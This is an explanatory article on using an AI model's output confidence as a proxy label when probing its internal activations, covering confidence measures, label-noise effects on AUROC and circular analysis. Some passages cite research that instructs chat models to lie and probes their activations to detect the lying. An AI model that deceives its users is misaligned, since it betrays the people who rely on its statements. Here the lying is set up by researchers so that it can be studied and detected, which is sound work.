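# Output confidence as a label for internal states in interpretability experiments

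## What output confidence is and how it becomes a label

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Output confidence is any measure of how sure the model appears of what it writes, whether researchers compute it from those probabilities or ask the model to state it. Developers mostly want such measures to catch wrong answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, also use them to label examples. They often look for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the model knows a fact, is deceiving its user, or leans towards an action it does not take. To find it, they need examples with and without the property, and output confidence offers a quick way to sort them. It then serves as a proxy label, an observable quantity that stands in for the hidden property.

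### A small experiment

Suppose a researcher asks a model a thousand factual questions. The researcher labels a fact "known" if the model gives its answer a probability above 0.9 and "unknown" if the probability is below 0.5, and excludes the rest. The researcher then trains a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to distinguish the two groups. The classifier succeeds, and the researcher concludes that the model has an internal sign of whether it knows something.

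The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

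pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, ordinarily 1. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 3.0 and 0.5, their probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. At a temperature of 2.5, the same logits give 0.73 and 0.27, and the fact drops out of the "known" group although nothing inside the model has changed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used a temperature of 2.5 to correct a model after training on human feedback had badly distorted its probabilities. This largely restored calibration, which means that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

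The classifier, called a probe, is usually a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector into a probability for the label. Researchers like this simplicity because, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026), a linear probe recovers only what the model already encodes linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the label on its own.

Most studies score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three known facts get probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown facts get 0.6 and 0.2. The known fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. Halving every probe score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration. AUROC is also useful when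 one class is much more common than the other. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trained a probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, using 1,600 problems that the model solved and 400 that it failed. Always predicting success on these problems would be right 80% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5, while the probe's AUROC was 0.93.

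In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the thousand-question experiment on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models each question eight times, in Arabic and in English, and called a fact known if at least 75% of the usable answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. In the three models they probed, a linear probe on the state just before the answer separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and the popularity of the question's subject at most 0.60. Their label is empirical accuracy, the share of repeated samples in which the model answers correctly, rather than a probability, and it requires an answer key. The probe's data also excluded weak facts and included as unknown only those with no correct answer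 in eight attempts.

### The measures, worked for one question

One of the thousand questions is "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose the model's complete answer is "Canberra" with probability 0.48, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.44 and "Sydney" with probability 0.08. Suppose also that each city name is one token, that "It's" is two, and that once the model has written "It", the rest of that answer is certain.

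The quickest measure is the probability of the first answer token, here 0.48 for "Canberra". It takes a single pass through the model, but it assumes that the answer starts at the first token. Chat models often write something else first. The LessWrong post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* describes mid-sized models that, when told to lie about whether a statement was true, tended to open with a stage direction such as "\*wink wink\*" before getting to "true" or "false". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the text that instruction-tuned models wrote in multiple-choice tests, and found that the scores heavily misrepresent the text, especially where a refusal is likely.

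Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Since each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, long answers tend to score low. The usual remedy, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. This leaves "Canberra" at 0.48 but raises "It's Canberra" from 0.44 to 0.76, the cube root of 0.44 × 1 × 1. The less likely string now has the higher confidence, because its average includes two tokens with probability 1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this method assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly true.

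Entropy (−Σ p ln p) measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1.10 when three answers are equally likely. For the three strings above, it is 0.92. Some researchers compute it over the next token only, while others average it over all the tokens of the answer. The margin is the most probable option's probability minus the runner-up's, here 0.48 − 0.44 = 0.04. It makes most sense in multiple-choice tests, where the runner-up is always a different answer.

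All of these are forms of logit confidence, which a researcher computes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For P(True), the researcher instead shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads off the probability of "True". If the model gives 0.55 to (A) and 0.40 to (B), P(True) is 0.58 after rescaling so that the two sum to 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that when the prompt has no worked examples, P(True) is poorly calibrated and close to one half for typical answers. They also trained a related measure, P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly before any answer is proposed.

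Researchers can measure agreement across samples without access to probabilities. They ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Twenty-five samples that matched the distribution exactly would contain 12 of "Canberra", 11 of "It's Canberra" and 2 of "Sydney", so agreement would be 0.48 for the most common string and 0.92 for the most common city. Empirical accuracy would also be 0.92, because Canberra is correct. If the model had instead named Sydney 23 times and Canberra twice, agreement on the city would still be 0.92, but empirical accuracy would be 0.08. Sydney would then be a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

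To measure verbalized confidence, the researcher asks the model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used two formats, one with ten labelled classes and one with a number from 0 to 100. Such numbers can cluster so tightly that no cut-off can separate the examples. With one model on one test, more than 98% of the numbers were exactly 100. Suppose the model in the Canberra example replies "95".

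The experiment's rule then gives this one fact any of its three fates:

| Measure | Value | Under the 0.9 / 0.5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, "Canberra" | 0.48 | unknown |
| Length-normalised probability, "Canberra" | 0.48 | unknown |
| Length-normalised probability, "It's Canberra" | 0.76 | left out |
| Probability of the city, both wordings added | 0.92 | known |
| P(True) | 0.58 | left out |
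| Agreement, counting strings | 0.48 | unknown |
| Agreement, counting cities | 0.92 | known |
| Verbalized confidence | 95 out of 100 | known |
| Entropy over strings / over cities | 0.92 / 0.28 | needs its own cut-off |
| Margin between strings / between cities | 0.04 / 0.84 | needs its own cut-off |

Which measure tracks correctness best is a matter for experiment. But much of the spread in this table has one cause.

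### One answer, several wordings

The probability a model assigns to a string mixes its confidence in the answer with its confidence in the wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, an entropy of 0.94. This model is quite sure about the city and undecided about the phrasing. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the entropy is still 0.94, although this second model is torn between cities. The entropies differ only when the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer are added together, which gives 0.33 for the first model and 0.94 for the second. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) write in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that sequence probability measures confidence in how the model makes a claim, not in the claim.

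Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*, where they scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada". When they changed "USA" to "U.S. of A.", a rare string, GPT-3 ranked "Canada" first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) worked out when the effect can change which option wins. Each option loses the probability that the model gives to its unlisted synonyms. This loss cannot change the winner if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "Canberra" has probability 0.48 and "Sydney" has 0.08. The gap is 0.40 and the probability outside the options is 0.44, so the loss could change the winner. If all of that 0.44 had belonged to "It's Sydney", Sydney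 would have had 0.52 in total against Canberra's 0.48, but Canberra would still have won on the listed wordings.

That result supports the choice of an answer but not a confidence label, because the label depends on how high the probability is and not just on which option ranks first. In the example, Canberra gets a much higher probability than Sydney, but the fact is still labeled unknown. A fact whose answer has one standard form, such as a year, will tend to pass a 0.9 threshold more easily than an equally familiar fact whose answer has four common phrasings.

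One way round this is to list the options with letters, so that each answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration from large models in this format. They thought it crucial to show the model the options first, since otherwise probability is split between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". This changes the task, however, because the model then only has to compare a few concrete options. Another way is to use semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. They sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. A second language model does the grouping, and it agreed with human judgement on 92.7% of cases in one question set and 95.5% in another.

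Grouping answers by meaning cannot help when a question has several correct answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may split its probability between camels and scorpions even if it has learned plenty about both. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 questions, each in a version with one right answer and a version with several. It scored each measure on how well it sorted good answers from bad, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, the score for sequence probability fell from 0.58 with one right answer to 0.42 with several, and the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

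Labels that use an answer key have the same problem when answers are graded. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, 6 of 200 facts counted as known in English, and 30 did after they accepted alternative names for the same thing. Guessing has the opposite effect, since it can raise the number of answers marked correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the question "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a number picked at random from that range answers correctly about three times in four.

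The problem also arises outside factual questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate how likely a model was to give harmful instructions. They could compute the probability of one specific harmful text in a single pass, or sample many replies and count those with useful content. The first method takes far less compute, but the probability of one text may be a poor guide to how often the model gives harmful instructions.

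### Label, filter or outcome

Studies put these measures to three different uses, and the conclusion a reader may draw depends on which.

In some experiments, confidence is the label that a probe is trained to predict. The clearest case is *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), in which Kossen, Han and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, computed semantic entropy, split the questions into high and low groups, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. This required no answer key. They chose the cut-off that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible, so it depends on how the entropies are distributed and has no built-in relation to what the model knows. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) also thresholds semantic entropy, and calls the result a label for uncertainty. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains one probe on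 its own uncertainty score, either cut at 0.5 or left continuous, and a separate probe on correctness. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise uses separate probes for whether the answer was right and for the confidence the model stated. These labels are sound as long as the claim is about the quantity they measure. The thousand-question experiment goes further by calling high probability "knowledge".

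Confidence can also be used to filter which examples enter a study. The LessWrong post on lying needed statements that the model could judge correctly before it was told to lie, so it kept only true-or-false statements that the model answered correctly with a "log probability bigger than 0.85". (A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the threshold was presumably a probability of 0.85.) *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, the workshop paper on the same work, covers 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The instructions in the prompt determined the honest and lying groups. The filter doesn't change the contrast between them, but it limits the finding to statements that the model answers correctly and with high confidence. The thousand-question experiment also filters by confidence, discarding everything between 0.5 and 0.9.

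In other experiments, confidence is the outcome of an intervention. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to test how that direction affects behaviour. Its vectors raise or lower the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence is the behaviour under study here, so it doesn't have to stand in for an internal state. A shift shows that the direction affects what the model reports, but not whether it also affects what the model knows.

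The first use causes most of the difficulty. The model computes its first-token probabilities from the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt. If the probe reads that same vector, the label is a function of the probe's own input, and a flexible enough probe could always recover it. Mahaut and colleagues list trained probes as one more family of confidence estimators, alongside sequence probability, verbalized confidence, agreement and token probabilities such as P(True). The probe in the thousand-question experiment might have found knowledge, but it might equally have found that the answer has only one usual wording or, as Kadavath and colleagues worried about their own P(IK), that the question is easy for anyone. The AUROC would look the same in each case, so readers of any such study need to ask what it has shown about the hidden property, given that its labels came from the output.

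## When a confidence label biases the result

Any proxy label mislabels some examples, and the harm depends on which ones. Let Z be the hidden property, such as whether the model knows a fact, C the model's confidence, and h the activations given to the probe. The researcher applies a cut-off to C to get the label Y, then trains and scores the probe on Y. The label is wrong wherever Y and Z differ. For example, the model may have low confidence in an answer it knows because it can phrase it in four ways, or high confidence in a misconception. If h can't be used to predict which labels are wrong, the errors lower the probe's score, but the researcher can still tell a good probe from a bad one. If it can, a probe can score well by predicting C, whether or not it has found Z.

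### Errors that the activations do not reveal

In the milder case the damage follows a simple formula. Let a be the share of the "known" group that the model does not in fact know, and b the share of the "unknown" group that it does know. Assume that errors in Y are independent of h given Z, so that to the probe a mislabelled fact looks like any other fact of its kind. AUROC(Y) depends on how the probe ranks random pairs, with one example from each group. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b) both labels in a pair are right, and the chance of a correct ranking equals the probe's AUROC for Z. With probability ab both are wrong, and it equals 1 minus that AUROC. In all other pairs the two examples are really of the same kind, so the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

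AUROC(Y) = (1 − a − b) × AUROC(Z) + (a + b) / 2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for any pair of groups that are fixed mixtures of true positives and true negatives. As long as a + b is below 1, a probe that is better at Z also gets the higher score on Y. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, two probes with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.78 and 0.71. Both scores fall towards 0.5 and the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.07, but the order stays the same. The narrower gap means the researcher needs more examples to be sure which probe is better. If a + b equals 1, the two groups have the same composition and the labels carry no information.

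Balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, has the same protection, and the paper gives evidence that essentially no other measure does. Ordinary accuracy doesn't, because the best cut-off for a classifier generally shifts with the labels' error rates, which the researcher doesn't know.

Some confidence labels contain random errors that the model's activations cannot predict. Suppose a researcher calls a fact known if the model answers correctly in at least six of eight samples. A fact that the model gets right 70% of the time will sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and nothing in the activations before the answer can predict which. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares models trained to state their confidence using two kinds of label, empirical accuracy over 20 samples and a probe's reading of the hidden state. Empirical accuracy was the better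 estimate of how often the model is right, yet the models more closely reproduced labels ordered by the probe's reading. The paper attributes this to empirical accuracy varying partly in ways that the hidden state does not encode. This explanation assumes that the models in training share the relevant representation with the model that the probe read. A close fit to a label may therefore mean only that the label was easy to read from the hidden state.

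Strictly, errors from sampling are not independent of h, because they are most common among facts near the cut-off. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied errors whose probability depends on the example. Such errors can change which probe has the highest AUROC. They do not change it if they are most common in borderline cases, become rarer as cases become clearer, and meet a technical condition on how the error rates for positives and negatives differ.

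They also tried this on images of handwritten sixes and sevens that a straight line could separate, flipping labels more often near the line. With 16% of the training labels wrong, an ordinary linear classifier still classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 94.5% with 30% of the labels wrong and 69% with 45% wrong. Their guarantees apply to learners that can fit any function, so a linear probe may not meet them even when the errors follow the pattern the guarantees assume.

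### Errors that the activations reveal

Confident errors don't have that pattern, because they can occur on facts the model is far from knowing. For example, suppose the model in the thousand-question experiment knows 500 of the answers. For now, a single cut-off separates high from low confidence, and the experiment keeps every question.

| | High confidence, labelled "known" | Low confidence, labelled "unknown" |
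|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 450 | 50 |
| Model does not know it | 200 | 300 |

An idealised confidence probe detects perfectly whether confidence is high, and an idealised knowledge probe detects perfectly whether the model knows the answer. The two probes agree on 750 questions.

| | Accuracy on the label | AUROC on the label | Accuracy on knowledge | AUROC on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
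| Confidence probe | 100% | 1.000 | 75% | 0.750 |
| Knowledge probe | 75% | 0.775 | 100% | 1.000 |

A researcher who validates both probes against the confidence label will pick the confidence probe and report that it detects knowledge perfectly, even though it misjudges a quarter of the questions. Testing on held-out questions would not reveal the mistake, because their labels come from the same rule.

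Even an imperfect confidence probe can score higher than the knowledge probe. If it were wrong about confidence on a random fifth of the questions, it would match 80% of the labels, compared with the knowledge probe's 75%, but it would be right about knowledge only 65% of the time.

The formula gives the right answer for the knowledge probe. Here a = 200/650 = 0.308 and b = 50/350 = 0.143, so a true AUROC of 1 becomes 0.549 + 0.225, or 0.775 when calculated from the unrounded values. Because a and b are the shares of each labelled group that are mislabelled, they are easy to confuse with the shares of known and unknown facts that are mislabelled, which are 10% and 40%. Using 0.1 and 0.4 would give 0.75.

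The formula gives 0.64 for the confidence probe, but the real score is 1. The independence assumption fails because, among the 500 facts the model doesn't know, the probe scores the 200 mislabeled facts higher than the 300 correctly labeled ones.

When errors are independent of h, even a perfect probe for Z can't score above 1 − (a + b)/2 on the label, which is 0.775 here. A researcher who has estimated a and b by grading some of the answers can check for dependence by comparing the probe's score with this ceiling. A score of 0.93, for example, would mean that the probe was picking up information about which labels were wrong. A score below the ceiling is inconclusive, because an imperfect confidence probe could also score that low.

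Collecting more questions doesn't remove the bias. The guarantees in the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues all require that, for every input, the probability of mislabeling a true positive and the probability of mislabeling a true negative sum to less than 1. If h determines whether C is high, they sum to 1 for every input, because at high confidence a known fact is never mislabeled and an unknown fact always is, while at low confidence the reverse is true. The label is then independent of Z given h, and extra examples only make the probe a better predictor of C.

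How often models are confidently wrong varies widely between datasets. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge whether claims were true. Among the half of the claims on which each model was most confident, the models were wrong on 12% of simple statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", 17% to 26% of claims in three sets of longer texts, and 39% of claims in TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions. The 31% in the worked example is within that range.

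The same experiment indicates how much the choice of probe matters. Gorbett and colleagues trained their probes on the truth of the claims, then scored both the probes and the models' own confidence against the truth on the confident half. On TruthfulQA, the median probe's AUROC was 0.18 or 0.30 higher than confidence's, depending on the type of probe. On the three sets of longer texts, the median advantage was between 0.01 and 0.12. Where a model is usually right when it is confident, confidence labels and truth labels are nearly the same, so probes trained on either will do about equally well. If Z and C coincide on every example, no analysis of those examples can separate them, which is a particular danger in studies of deception.

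### Why a late probe can recover confidence

So far the argument has taken for granted that h reveals C. Near the output it has to, because the model computes its probabilities from h. In their notation, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write z for the residual stream after the last layer and the final normalisation, and uₜ for the vector that the model uses to score token t. The logit of t is the dot product z · uₜ. Its log-probability is z · uₜ − K, where K depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary and is not linear in z. For any two tokens t and s, K cancels:

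log P(t) − log P(s) = z · (uₜ − uₛ)

The log-odds, the difference between two log-probabilities, is thus an exactly linear function of z. Suppose a researcher asks true-or-false questions and labels an example positive if "True" has a probability above 0.9, with "False" taking the rest. An example is then positive when its log-odds exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. A linear probe that reads z at the position where the model answers could reproduce every label without training by using the vector for "True" minus the vector for "False" as its weights. An AUROC of 1 in such a study would follow from the architecture and would not be evidence about the hidden property.

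This exact result applies to confidence in one particular answer when the two answer tokens are fixed. If the label instead means high confidence in whichever answer is more probable, both large positive and large negative log-odds count as confident, and a single weighted sum can't capture that. For open-ended questions, the leading tokens change from one question to the next, so no single direction works for all of them. In both cases z still fully determines logit confidence in the next token, but a probe may need a nonlinear rule to recover it. Agreement across samples and verbalized confidence depend on tokens the model has not yet produced, so z is not guaranteed to determine them.

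Normalisation is a smaller complication. Many probes read the residual stream before the final normalisation, which in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescales the vector according to its overall size. A linear probe can recover a cut-off at a probability of 0.9 only approximately, because that cut-off shifts with the size of the vector. A cut-off at 0.5 is unaffected because it corresponds to log-odds of zero.

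Probing an earlier layer may not avoid the problem. Confidence is no longer mathematically guaranteed to be readable there, but it may still be. Because the residual stream is a running sum, applying the same readout to an intermediate layer gives an estimate of the log-odds at that depth. This technique is called the logit lens, and its accuracy depends on the model and the layer.

The residual stream also holds much besides confidence. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a named object was present. Linear probes on the best layer recovered nearly every property of the image with almost perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question hadn't mentioned. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly reflected things that change the answer, such as noise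 the researchers had added to the image. A label made from those two logits would therefore partly sort images by how noisy they were. A probe trained on that label could succeed by detecting the noise, the log-odds or whether the model had recognised the object, and its score alone would not show which.

### What happens when the middle goes

The original experiment did not use a single cut-off but dropped every fact with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9. This looks like a precaution, since it removes the doubtful cases. Suppose that the boundary between high and low confidence in the worked example was 0.7, and that the 1,000 questions break down like this:

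| Confidence | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 110 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 190 |

The filter leaves 600 questions. The share of wrong labels falls from 25% to 18%, and the knowledge probe's AUROC on the label rises from 0.775 to 0.85. But 100 of the 110 remaining wrong labels are confident errors, which no confidence filter can catch because their high confidence makes them look like the best examples of knowledge.

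The discarded questions were also the most informative. The two probes disagree on 250 questions in the full set, and 140 of these are in the middle confidence band, which the filter removes. In that band, the confidence probe correctly identifies whether the model knows the answer only 65% of the time, compared with 82% on the questions the filter keeps. Because confidence is a weak indicator of knowledge in the middle band, a probe that still separates known facts from unknown ones there must be using some other signal. Filtering raises the reported score but leaves fewer questions for testing whether a probe detects something other than confidence.

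Selecting by confidence does not in itself bias the result. Gorbett and colleagues also selected by confidence, but they labeled the claims by whether they were true. Their filter kept both confident right answers and confident wrong ones, which made it harder to pass the test by detecting confidence.

### The same mistake in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have encountered a similar problem. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) describe "double dipping", the use of the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. This distorts the results whenever they are not independent of the selection under the null hypothesis that the effect is absent. They examined all 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them.

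One of their demonstrations used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected the voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan, that responded differently between conditions, and then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier appeared to decode both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance, as did decoding of the task from the real scans. Decoding of the object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated the real object effect and produced a false task effect, and the original scores gave no way to tell which was real.

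Picking voxels is one form of selection. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also counts dividing the data into groups by a criterion tied to the outcome. In its example, a researcher finds no overall change in how neurons respond to a treatment, then groups the neurons by their activity before the treatment and finds an effect.

The test that Kriegeskorte and colleagues propose applies directly here. The null hypothesis is that the model has no internal sign of knowledge apart from its confidence. Even if this were true, a last-layer probe trained on a confidence label would score close to 1, so its score is not evidence against the null.

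Their main remedy, testing on new data, works less well for confidence labels. In the brain scans, the distortion came from random noise shared by the selection and the test, and new data have new noise. A confidence label is systematically related to the activations, and that relationship is the same in every batch of questions. The researcher needs a different way of measuring Z.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes how circular reasoning leads researchers to present existing knowledge as a new discovery, which is closer to the probing case. He estimates that this affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. He proposes building what is already known into a benchmark model and testing each supposed discovery against it. For a probe, the existing knowledge is that late activations encode output confidence,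 and the natural benchmark is a predictor that uses only the model's output.

### When the label does no harm

None of this applies if the study's claim is about the output. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict what a model would do before it had written anything. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with the probes reading the 18th of its 32 layers at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted which answer the model would reach after writing out its reasoning, whether it would decline to answer, and whether it would follow a required format. Each probe made a prediction only when its score passed a threshold chosen to make it right about 90% of the time. Otherwise, the model generated its output as usual. On 27 text classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average and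 lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

Ashok and May also predicted confidence itself. One experiment used the confidence the model stated, and another used perplexity, the inverse of the length-normalised probability. In the perplexity experiment they kept the most confident quarter and the least confident quarter of the answers and discarded the middle half. Confidence is the right label here, because they wanted to forecast low-confidence output and didn't claim to have found knowledge, but discarding the middle half still restricts the result to clear cases. This was also their hardest task, and the probes typically made a prediction on only about 4% of the test questions.

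When Ashok and May instead trained probes to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect a property that the model itself can't identify. Other studies, including the one on arithmetic problems, have predicted correctness well from internal activations, so the failure may be specific to their models and questions. Their result still shows that a method can predict several kinds of output behaviour without predicting whether the answers are right. If they had used low perplexity as a label for knowledge, they could have reported success at predicting knowledge.

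A confidence label is also safe if the researcher checks the probe against an independent measure of the hidden property. In the worked example, grading a random hundred questions with an answer key would be enough to tell the two probes apart, because the knowledge probe would be right on all of them and the confidence probe on about 75, give or take 4. Real probes differ by less, so telling them apart takes a larger sample. The researcher can also use the graded sample to estimate a and b for the ceiling. The researcher's claims then depend on the graded questions, and the confidence labels are only an easy way to get training data.

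Even so, a good score on independent labels doesn't prove that a probe detects anything beyond confidence. The confidence probe in the example predicts knowledge fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a claim that the model represents knowledge separately would require a comparison with confidence.

### Questions to ask of a study

1. Is the claim about the output, such as what the model will answer or how sure it will sound? If so, the result is unaffected.
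2. Did the researcher score the probe on labels from another source, such as an answer key? If so, that score is unaffected, but the probe may still be reading only confidence.
3. If confidence supplied the labels for the final score, could the probe tell from its input which of them were wrong? If so, treat the result as biased. This is certain for a late-layer probe that reads the logits behind its own label, and likely for any probe that scores above 1 − (a + b)/2.
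4. Do the wrong labels come from chance, such as the luck of sampling or slips in grading? If so, the result is weakened. The true AUROC is further from 0.5 than the reported one, and comparisons between probes usually hold.
5. Did the researcher drop examples with middling confidence? If so, the result covers only the extremes, and any bias will be harder to see.

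## Labelling what a model knows

Researchers who study factual knowledge usually label a fact as known if the model answers correctly, gives its answer a high probability, judges the answer true when asked (a high P(True)), or repeats it across samples. Each of these rules mislabels some facts, and the rules fail on different facts.

| Rule for "known" | Errors in the "known" group | Errors in the "unknown" group |
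|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Lucky guesses | Knowledge the prompt fails to elicit; right answers the grader rejects |
| High probability | Confident errors | Answers with several common wordings |
| High P(True) | Wrong answers the model also endorses | Right answers the model fails to recognise |
| Agreement across samples | Mistakes the model makes every time | Answers that vary in wording, unless grouped by meaning |

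Lucky guesses are common because models rarely decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. How often a guess succeeds depends on the question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) marks which of 24 kinds of question are hard to guess. Capital cities are easier to guess because there are only about 200, and professions because a few of them cover many people, but a person's spouse could be any of billions. Repeated sampling only partly guards against lucky guesses, because a model that answers with the most common profession whenever it is unsure will be right in every sample for anyone who has that profession.

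The labelling rule also affects how much the model appears to know. On the hard-to-guess questions that Gekhman and colleagues kept, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right 21% of the time with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Yet 44% of the questions had at least one correct answer among 1,000 samples. The grading method matters too, since exact string matching recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers in those samples, depending on the kind of question.

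### Probes against queries

Elicitation failures are harder to detect, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or failed to produce it. One can compare a query, which reads the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, with a probe, which reads its hidden state. If the probe is right more often, this suggests but does not prove that the model knows more than its answers show.

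In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined that conclusion in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-choice questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in all six comparisons, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe was 62.5% accurate and the outputs 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches, compared with 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on true-or-false claims.

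They then compared the confidence of the probe and the query when the two disagreed. If the model knew an answer and suppressed it, the probe should be confidently right where the query is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements at least one of the two was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The query did better on some questions, and a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons.

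The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had been trained on labelled examples and the query had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, querying it was more accurate than probing the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the sets, and less accurate by 1.7 on the third. GPT-J's 50.4% on the true-or-false claims is chance level, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the pattern of disagreements. A gap between probe and query can therefore result from a bad query.

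In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann questioned in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* whether the probes had found truth. They retested two early methods and found that probes that worked on plain statements failed on negated ones, although a probe that had learned truth should handle both. They argued that other properties can coincide with truth in the training sentences, such as whether people commonly make the claim, and that accuracy on similar sentences cannot show which property a probe has learned. Servedio et al. (2025) later objected that many such studies relied on synthetic statements, and built a more realistic and difficult dataset.

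Newer comparisons confirm that the result depends on the query. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether six models' answers were correct, using either classifiers on the models' internal activity or each model's rating of its answer from 0 to 100. For Llama 2 7B on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, a classifier reached 77.6% accuracy. The model's rating reached 63.4%, barely above the 62.1% from always predicting the more common outcome. For Llama 3 8B, the rating was slightly more accurate than the best classifier, at 78.9% against 78.2%.

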